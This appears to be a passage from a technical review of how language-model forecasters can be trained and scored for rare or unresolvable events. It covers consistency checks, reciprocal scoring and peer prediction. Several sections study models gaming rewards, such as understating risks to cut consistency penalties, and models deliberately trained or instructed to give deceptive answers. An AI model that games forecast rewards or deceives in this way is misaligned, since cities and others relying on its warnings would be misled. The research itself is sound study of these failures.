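Most of AlphaBet's improvement over the untrained model came from turning evidence into better probabilities. When both models read the same articles, AlphaBet scored about 0.06 better. Its searches also found slightly more useful articles, but these improved the scores of every model that read them by only 0.011 to 0.016. Practice at searching still seems to matter. Ye and colleagues trained the same base model with OpenForecaster's recipe, which supplies the articles instead of having the model search for them. That model searched and read less than the untrained one, and its Brier score on the main test was worse, at 0.765.

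Forecasting each question on four dates does not add events, so a set of questions that happens to contain none still contains none. If an unlikely event does happen, it counts against every low forecast that came before it, even where the low probability was correct. AlphaBet therefore gets more out of each event but cannot make up for having too few.

### Market prices as labels

A developer can remove some of the luck from scoring by comparing forecasts with a market price instead of an outcome. In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. If the market price implied a 30% chance of an event, a forecast of 30% earned the highest reward. Training also didn't have to wait for questions to resolve, because an open question already has a price.

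Levy first tested how much luck matters, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model earned a reward for getting close to the correct answer. For a second model, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and flipped a weighted coin, so a problem with the answer 30 had a 30% chance of being labeled 100 and was otherwise labeled 0. A third model earned a reward only for writing its answer in the right format. After training on 512 problems, the first model gave the correct answer about 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. The coin-flip model averaged about 65% over several runs, so training on coin flips seemed to be worse than training with no information about the answers.

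This probably exaggerates the harm done by luck. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the training used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and that this weakens the results based on outcomes. The division would pull the coin-flip model's correct answer of 30 toward 15.5 and then even lower, but it would not distort the first model's answers, because its labels never varied. The experiment therefore mixes the effects of luck and a faulty algorithm. It also used few examples. *Future-as-Label* and the supply-chain study each had about ten times as many questions, and their models learned from outcomes alone.

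On the Polymarket questions, training raised the smallest model's average log score from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training. But these scores measure how closely each model agreed with the market, so we can't use them to judge which model was better at predicting events.

A rough calculation supports Lee and colleagues' view that prices make better labels when comparable events are scarce. If an event has a 1% risk, using a single outcome as the estimate of that risk gives an average squared error of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. A price that is wrong by one percentage point has a squared error of 0.0001. It would take the average of 99 comparable outcomes to match that accuracy. But a model trained on prices will also learn any consistent mistake in them.

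Xu and colleagues list thin trading, herding and participants' own errors as weaknesses of market prices. The resulting mistakes matter most for very unlikely events. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at 50%, but it can be ten times the true risk at 0.1%. Traders also have little reason to correct it. Suppose an event has a 0.1% risk, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 1 cent. A trader who knows the true risk can buy the opposite contract for 99 cents and expect to make 0.9 cents. If the event takes a year to resolve, a savings account may pay more.

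A model trained on that price would learn to predict 1%, and the city that orders emergency supplies when the forecast reaches 0.5% would waste its money. Later training wouldn't correct the error, because the model's reward doesn't depend on actual outcomes.

### Adding rare events and correcting afterwards

Another option is to change the mix of cases. Suppose a developer has 10,000 past cases with a base rate of 1%. Keeping all 100 events and a random 270 of the 9,900 non-events gives a training set with 27% events, about the same share as in the news questions used to compare the five scoring rules. This makes training steadier because, at a base rate of 1%, a batch of 32 questions has a 72% chance of containing no events, and every reward in such a batch favors lower forecasts. At 27%, nearly every batch contains several events.

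The trained model will then overstate real risks, as the models trained on balanced medical data did, but the developer can correct for this with Bayes' rule. The odds of an event equal the base-rate odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is when the event is coming than when it is not. The enriched training set changes only the base-rate odds, so

corrected odds = stated odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

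In this example the factor is (0.01/0.99) / (0.27/0.73), or about 0.027. A stated probability of 50% has odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by the factor gives 0.027, so the corrected probability is about 2.7%.

| Stated probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 27% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 99% | 73% |

The correction assumes that events and non-events in the training set are like real ones, and that only their proportions differ. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, make a similar assumption when they calculate what share of warnings will be right at different base rates. In their hospital data, about 2% of patients had a cardiac arrest. A language model flagged 42.5% of those patients in advance, but it also flagged about a quarter of the others, so only 3.7% of its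 warnings were right. If it flagged the same share of each group in a set where 27% of patients had an arrest, about 38% of its warnings would be right.

Choosing non-events at random satisfies the assumption, but taking them from the news probably does not, because the press tends to cover outbreaks that looked dangerous and ignore the rest. In a hypothetical example, alarming early reports precede 90% of epidemics, 45% of the non-events in the training set and 5% of real non-events. Given an alarming report, the model predicts a 43% chance of an epidemic, which is right for its training set. The correction lowers this to 2%, but the true risk is 15%, so the advisor would understate the risk in the cases where a warning matters.

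The developer also has to know the real base rate. If that rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, a stated 50% should become 0.27%, a tenth of the earlier figure. In the supply-chain study, the rate of shocks fell by almost a third between the training and test periods, and nobody could have known the new rate until the test months were over. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no count from which to estimate the rate.

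## Questions that resolve years from now: checking forecasts against one another

Developers can't score a forecast for 2050 until then, but they can check today whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. Suppose an advisor gives an epidemic a 2% chance this year and a 1% chance within five years. At least one figure must be wrong, because an epidemic this year is also an epidemic within five years. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) presents an automated test for contradictions like this one and reports that more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. Consistency is much less useful as a training reward, because a model can make its forecasts consistent without making them accurate.

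### Writing the related questions

Paleka and colleagues began with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended, so the forecasts could also be scored for accuracy.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then combined these into groups of logically related questions. Given one question about a US law on AI in energy management and another about a national AI policy in Canada, it might write a third asking whether both would happen. Random pairings can be absurd, so a model rated 2,000 of them for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. A further pass rejected groups with faulty logic, such as a "negation" whose detailed conditions were not the exact opposite of the original's. The forecaster answered every question separately.

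Each group tests one of ten rules. P(A) is the probability the forecaster gives to event A.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than P(A) + P(B) |
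| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

### Measuring a contradiction

One way to measure a violation is to treat the probabilities as prices. At 2% and 1%, a contract paying $1 if an epidemic comes this year costs 2 cents, and one paying $1 if it comes within five years costs 1 cent. A trader sells the one-year contract, buys the five-year contract and keeps the 1 cent difference. If no epidemic comes within five years, neither contract pays. If one comes this year, the two payments cancel. If the first comes later in the five years, the trader also collects $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that makes money whatever happens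 a *Dutch book*.

At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues assume that prices move as the trader bets. Moving an event's price from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. The trader does best here by moving both prices to about 1.4%. For two forecasts a and b that ought to be equal, or that are in the wrong order as these are, the guaranteed profit is

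−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))),

which is 0.0017 in this case. The payments are differences in log score, so replacing both forecasts with 1.4% would improve their combined log score by at least 0.0017 whatever happened.

The other measure is a statistical test. It imagines an honest forecaster who runs 400 simulations of the future for each question and reports how often the event occurs. Such a forecaster would contradict itself slightly by chance. Forecasts of 2% and 1% correspond to 8 and 4 simulations out of 400, a gap of little more than one standard deviation. For this pair the measure is

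|a − b| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

or 0.057.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the betting profit reaches 0.01 or the statistical measure exceeds 0.129. An advisor that gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite would roughly reach either limit. The epidemic forecasts therefore pass both tests, and the advisor would have to give an epidemic this year a probability of about 4% before the forecasts failed either one. Even forecasts of 1% for this year and 0.1% for the next five years, this year included, would pass. A city that orders emergency supplies at a risk of 0.5% would order them after the first forecast but not after the second.

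Some tolerance makes sense, since a model may give 48% on one run and 50% on the next. But for rare events, the average size of the violations is more informative than the number that exceed the limit. The betting measure suits rare events fairly well because it weights a gap between 1% and 2% about 17 times as heavily as one between 50% and 51%.

### How well consistency predicted accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them both with and without written reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini, among the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. The table shows how closely each forecaster's average violation tracked its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

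| Check | Betting, site questions | Betting, news questions | Statistical, site questions | Statistical, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
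| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The conditional check did best, with the only correlation above 0.9 (0.92). The and-or check was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, and the negation check was informative on one set of questions but not on the other. This may be because some checks are too easy to pass. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, failing only the conditional, "but" and double conditional checks. The conditional check fails because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. On the news questions, the three checks this forecaster fails had the highest correlations on the betting measure.

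This comparison included at most 14 forecasters, so the smaller correlations could easily be due to chance. Stronger models also tend to be better at everything, but errors on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated less strongly with the Brier score (0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions) than the combined checks did.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 newer models forecasting the next day's share price movements. The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Consistency also separated the models more clearly. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency, but only 32 in accuracy. However,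 these were everyday price movements, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for events with a 1% risk.

How a tester asks the questions also affects how consistent the forecasts are. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, inconsistency almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 related questions in a single prompt. It rose when they asked the questions separately and added an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Separate prompts are the more realistic test because users rarely ask for a full set of related forecasts.

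### Forecasts for 2028 and beyond

Paleka and colleagues generated 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them. They expect consistency to predict accuracy here too, but nobody can confirm this until the questions resolve. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B how share prices would move on a single day 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar at all three horizons, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day.

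Training a model on outcomes can make its long-range forecasts more consistent even when consistency isn't rewarded. Chandak and colleagues ran consistency checks on long-term forecasts by OpenForecaster8B, which was trained on questions about past news, and found that this training had made the forecasts much more consistent.

### Consistency as a reward

A reward for consistency would need no outcomes at all, which makes it attractive for catastrophes. The trouble is that it says nothing about how high the risks should be. Suppose an epidemic has a 2% chance of starting in each of the next five years, and three advisors give these forecasts:

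| Advisor | This year | Within five years | Not within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent | 0.02% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Accurate | 2% | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Alarmist | 20% | 67% | 33% |

All three are consistent and would earn the same reward. A model could give every catastrophe a near-zero probability and still pass every check. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly consistent.

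When risks are small, a model that still contradicts itself can reduce its penalty by understating all of them, without resolving any contradiction. If the advisor that gave forecasts of 2% and 1% divides both by ten, the guaranteed profit falls from 0.0017 to 0.00017, although 0.2% and 0.1% contradict each other just as plainly. Multiplying the original forecasts by ten raises the profit to 0.020.

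Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measures might learn to satisfy them without forecasting better. They saw something similar with their ArbitrageForecaster, which involves no training. It asks a model several related questions and replaces the model's answer with the corrected probability, as the trader replaced 2% and 1% with 1.4%. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions after four rounds of correction. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

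| Rule used for the correction | Average violation of that rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Correcting for negation removed most of those contradictions, but it made the forecasts less accurate and increased violations of several other rules. In the epidemic example, if 2% was right for this year and the five-year figure was wrong, moving both to 1.4% improves their combined score but gives a worse answer to someone who asked about this year.

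### Experiments that trained on consistency

In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed consistency as an extra reward for forecasters, but they did not test it. They noted that the winner of a Metaculus contest for AI forecasters had improved its predictions by asking about related possibilities. For a question about whether GDP growth would first turn negative in the fall, for example, it also asked about summer and winter.

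The clearest test of such a reward used facts instead of forecasts. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions and also penalized it for the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it. Contradictions between claims and their negations almost vanished, but in two of the four runs the model stopped tracking the truth. It either gave 50% to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

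Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers mostly solved the problem. Eight of ten runs then met the standard for stability. Accuracy on new facts averaged 84.8%, compared with 83.2% when training used neither the consistency penalty nor the Brier penalty, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four fell to 51% accuracy.

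Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models to keep their probabilities steady when answering the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, which improved calibration without reducing accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained an assistant on logically consistent labels that the original model could predict from one another. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels. But that method relies on what a model already knows, and a model has no comparable knowledge of which catastrophes will happen by 2050. None of these experiments trained a model to forecast events, so they don't show whether a consistency reward would make forecasts more accurate.

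Paleka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could make the reward harder to cheat by searching for questions on which the model will contradict itself. Dragonevskiy trained a simple adversary that learned to place about 75% of its bets on genuine contradictions. This helps against a model that has only memorized a few rules, but not against the complacent advisor in the table, whose answers contain no contradictions.

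*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for using consistency much more widely in training, but recommends combining it with rewards for true answers or limiting how far it can change the model. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) also treats consistency as an addition to other training signals. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that common ways of reducing calibration error left logical contradictions unchanged, so calibration training does not make consistency training redundant.

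For warnings, these checks could extend what a model learns from short-term outcomes to its longer forecasts. Suppose a model has learned from many past years that a certain kind of flood has a 2% chance each year. The consequence check then requires a five-year forecast of at least 2%. The "but" check requires that forecast to equal this year's risk plus the chance that the first flood comes in one of the four years after. A five-year forecast that was too low would then contradict a one-year forecast that outcomes had already corrected. However, an unprecedented catastrophe has no past outcomes from which to correct the one-year forecast.

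## Forecasts of human extinction: scoring forecasters against each other

Consistency checks cannot show how high a risk should be, so a developer who wants to reward forecasts for 2100 needs another stand-in for the outcome. Skilled people's estimates are an obvious choice. Human extinction is the hardest case because nobody would survive to record it. Anyone who checks such a forecast will find that extinction did not happen, and every proper score will then favor the forecaster who said 0%. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score forecasters against each other. These scores are available quickly and depend less on luck, but they can reward a mistake if enough forecasters share it.

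### A tournament on the risk of extinction

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were experts, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organizers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts, because no prize could depend on whether humanity survives until 2100.

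According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave extinction caused by AI a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. A developer who used these medians as substitute labels would have to choose between numbers that differ sixfold for extinction from any cause and about eightfold for extinction caused by AI.

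The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk from every source. This is only weak evidence that the risks are low, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, which gives those with typical views an advantage at guessing typical views. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Rewarding participants for predicting the group would have favored lower estimates whether or not those estimates were accurate.

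### What the first answers revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the progress AI actually made:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
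| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results don't clearly favor the experts' higher estimate of the risk from AI, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

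Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rule's success partly to the many unlikely events that did not happen. Always predicting "no tornado" had the same advantage in 1884. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so a developer who uses human estimates as labels should prefer a panel's median to one person's estimate.

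The forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so their track records don't yet show whether 6% or 1% is the better label for extinction risk.

### Paying forecasters to predict another team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more systematic way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pays each forecaster according to how close their estimate is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work carefully can best predict its median by working carefully too.

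Scoring forecasters against each other makes scores for rare events depend much less on luck. The Brier score needs roughly 2,000 outcomes to tell a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, but here a single question is enough if the other team's median is 1%. However, that question shows only which forecast is closer to the other team's median.

Honesty also depends on what forecasters expect of one another. Suppose three people win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that this agreement no longer holds if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

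Forecasters must also expect the other team to be unbiased and to have the same information. A forecaster who has read a revealing article in an obscure language will score better by ignoring it if the other team has missed it. A large team is less likely to miss it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one language model would help much less, because they would tend to miss the same things.

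A simplified version of the paper's mathematical model shows the effect of a shared bias. Suppose the truth is θ and the other forecasters' average report is f̄. Leaving aside the cost of effort, a forecaster who reports f loses

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²,

where α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake and π is the size of the prize for agreement. If everyone has independent, unbiased information, a forecaster's own estimate is the best guess of both θ and f̄, so reporting it is the best policy.

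Now suppose everyone else's reports are too low by an amount b, and one forecaster notices. The report that minimizes this forecaster's loss is

f = θ − bπ / (α + π).

A larger prize leads the forecaster to repeat more of the error. A language model trained only on this reward would have an α of zero, so it would learn to repeat the whole error.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the actual outcomes. A second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't affect the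 chance of winning. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, so more negative numbers mean smaller errors.

| Basis for the prize | Error of the central estimate | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable on central estimates, and both beat the lottery group. The group paid for actual outcomes did slightly better on the second measure, which adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each participant's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. This measure is a poor guide to how well people described the uncertainty, because participants minimize it by giving the same number for all five percentiles.

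This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to forecast carefully. But the study asked about ordinary quantities only weeks ahead, and its 17 superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A panel forecasting extinction could not be rewarded for accuracy in this way, because it would have no outcomes to be scored against.

In the second study, run in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records tried to predict only each other's forecasts. They estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies, or combinations of policies, would change the total. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But the median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the United States reported nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of that year.

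Forecasters paid for actual outcomes might have been just as wrong, so the study doesn't show that reciprocal scoring caused the error. But outcome-based payments would eventually have penalized the error, while under reciprocal scoring anyone who had foreseen 317,000 deaths would have earned less for saying so. In a survey afterward, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

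### Correcting for an unreliable stand-in

Sometimes a developer has a stand-in for the outcome and knows how often it is wrong. For example, an AI model might read the news and record whether an outbreak occurred. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to correct a score for the stand-in's errors.

Let m be the chance that the stand-in records "no" when the event happened, and a the chance that it records "yes" when the event did not happen. Let S₁ and S₀ be the proper scores that a forecast would receive if the event happened and if it did not. The *surrogate score* is

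[(1 − a)S₁ − mS₀] / (1 − a − m) if the stand-in records "yes",
[(1 − m)S₀ − aS₁] / (1 − a − m) if it records "no".

Averaged over the stand-in's errors, this score equals the one the forecast would have received from the true outcome, so forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. This requires that the developer know both error rates, that the errors not depend on the forecast, and that the two rates not add up to 1, because the stand-in would then carry no information about the event.

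When events are rare, the method is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Suppose an outbreak has a 1% chance of happening, and the stand-in misses 10% of outbreaks and reports 2% of non-outbreaks as outbreaks. It will record "yes" 2.9% of the time, and a model trained on those raw records would learn to forecast that figure. The surrogate score corrects the forecast to 1%. But if the developer assumes a false-alarm rate of 2%, the best-scoring forecast rises to 2.1% when the true rate is 3% and falls to zero when the true rate is 1%.

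The correction also adds noise, so even with the right error rates, distinguishing a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% takes about 7,100 questions in this example, compared with about 2,000 when the developer knows the true outcomes. For extinction, nobody could measure the stand-in's miss rate, because that requires cases in which the event happened.

Liu and Chen also propose a version that uses other forecasters' reports as the stand-in. It estimates their error rates from how often one, two or three forecasters say "yes" to the same question. For honest reporting to be the best strategy, there must be many questions and forecasters, and each forecaster must use the same strategy throughout. The forecasters' errors must also be independent given the true answer, and the organizer must know whether "yes" or "no" is the more common answer. On data from a forecasting competition, the resulting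 scores came close to the participants' true Brier scores.

When forecasters give probabilities, this version turns each one into a "yes" or "no" by a random draw, which works badly for rare events. The calibrated flood forecaster, for example, gives 8.2% to towns by rivers and 0.2% to the rest. Random draws from these forecasts come out "yes" for only about 7% of the towns that flood and 0.9% of those that do not. The two error rates add up to 0.94, so the correction makes the gap between a "yes" score and a "no" score about 17 times as large as usual. The developer would need very many questions to average out the noise.

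### A market that pays by its last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a prediction market that needs no outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast closer to where it finished. If the previous forecast was q₀, a forecaster changed it to q, and the final one was r, the payment is

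r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and so should be the best informed. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that all the forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent of the others' evidence given the outcome. Enough people must also forecast between any paid forecaster and the final one, or the paid forecaster might profit by misleading the final one.

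Under the formula, a forecaster who correctly raises the estimate of a rare risk from 0.1% to 1% gains 0.014 if the market closes at 1%, the same as the average gain from log scoring on real outcomes. If later forecasters don't believe the warning and return the estimate to 0.1%, the forecaster loses 0.007. Forecasters are unlikely to have independent evidence on subjects such as extinction, where most people read the same few reports.

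Srinivasan and colleagues add that when very large outcomes are fairly common, their probabilities may be hard to elicit, and errors in those probabilities could be catastrophic.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied a related idea to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer was. An answer scores well if reading it helps the expert predict the others. For answer Aₛ, the score is

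Σ [log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ)],

where Pr is the expert's probability, and the sum covers every answer Aₜ and every expert, if there are several. The expert needs no answer key and can be much weaker than the models it helps to score.

The main theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium if the models and experts share prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives higher scores on average. A second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when prior beliefs differ, provided the pool of models and experts is large and diverse enough.

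In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used peer prediction to rank answers to a large set of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, as the expert. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one recovered most of the lost accuracy. The usual method, having a model judge the answers directly, recovered less, even with a judge of 7 billion parameters.

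Peer prediction had the greatest advantage over direct judgment when the models being tested were much stronger than the expert. Direct judgments were worse than random guesses at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer reduces the accuracy of its predictions more and gets a lower score.

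A stronger expert can make the method fail. In another test, peer-prediction scores correlated with correct answers at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, but nobody can run that check for extinction.

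Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on judgment, so the mathematics result may be a poor guide to them. None of the experiments trained a model to give probabilities for future events.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

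All of these methods have trouble when most forecasters make the same mistake. Qiu and colleagues tested an extreme case by instructing one, two or three of four models to deceive. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, the honest models scored better when one model was deceptive, but the deceptive models scored better when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

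Honest models can cause the same problem. Suppose an expert expects each model to warn of a certain danger 10% of the time, and raises that to 50% for the other models once one model warns. If one model spots a real danger that all the others miss, its warning lowers the expert's chance that each of the others stays silent from 90% to 50%. The warning therefore scores log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, for each silent model. Silence would have scored about +0.05 for each, because it would have raised that chance from 90% to 94%. Training on this reward would teach the model to stay silent about the danger.

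Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so they may well make the same mistakes. Adding more models to the pool helps only if their mistakes differ. A developer could include models from different companies and specialist forecasting systems that use other data, but would still need real outcomes to measure how independent their errors are.

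Human panels can share mistakes too. If a developer had trained a model in 2022 to match the superforecasters' estimates of AI progress, the model would have learned to give the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance. The format of a question can also produce a shared error. In a survey of the public linked to the tournament, estimates of extinction risks were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament did not test this. If both teams in a reciprocal-scoring contest answer in percentages, comparing their answers can't reveal such an error.

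### Platforms that reward exaggeration

Public forecasting sites are another source of substitute labels, but their scoring rules can distort the forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found that the score then used by Good Judgment Open and several related sites was not proper. These sites averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open. If an event happened early, the question closed early and the first few days determined the whole score, but if the event did not happen, those days were only a small part of a long average.

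Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". A forecaster who says r for the first two weeks and 0% afterward has an expected penalty of

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

The best value of r is 74%. The rule has the same effect as counting a miss 26 times as heavily as a false alarm, so it rewards alarmism even though each day's score is proper. The distortion grows as the period of danger gets shorter. For a 1% risk on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but this comes from putting 1 instead of 0.01 into their formula.)

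Perhaps few forecasters exploit the rule deliberately, but those who happen to start with high forecasts will score better and may learn to keep doing it. On a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, the crowd's early forecasts were too high, as the rule encourages. An AI advisor trained to match such forecasts could learn to exaggerate sudden dangers, such as the outbreak of a war.

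Prizes for the top few places cause a different distortion. In a simulated contest with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who changed their answer to 0% or 100% on the question where their estimate was closest to 50% were the most likely to finish in the top five, while equally skilled forecasters who reported their honest estimates were the least likely. An extreme answer usually makes a forecaster's expected score worse, but it raises the chance of an exceptionally good score.

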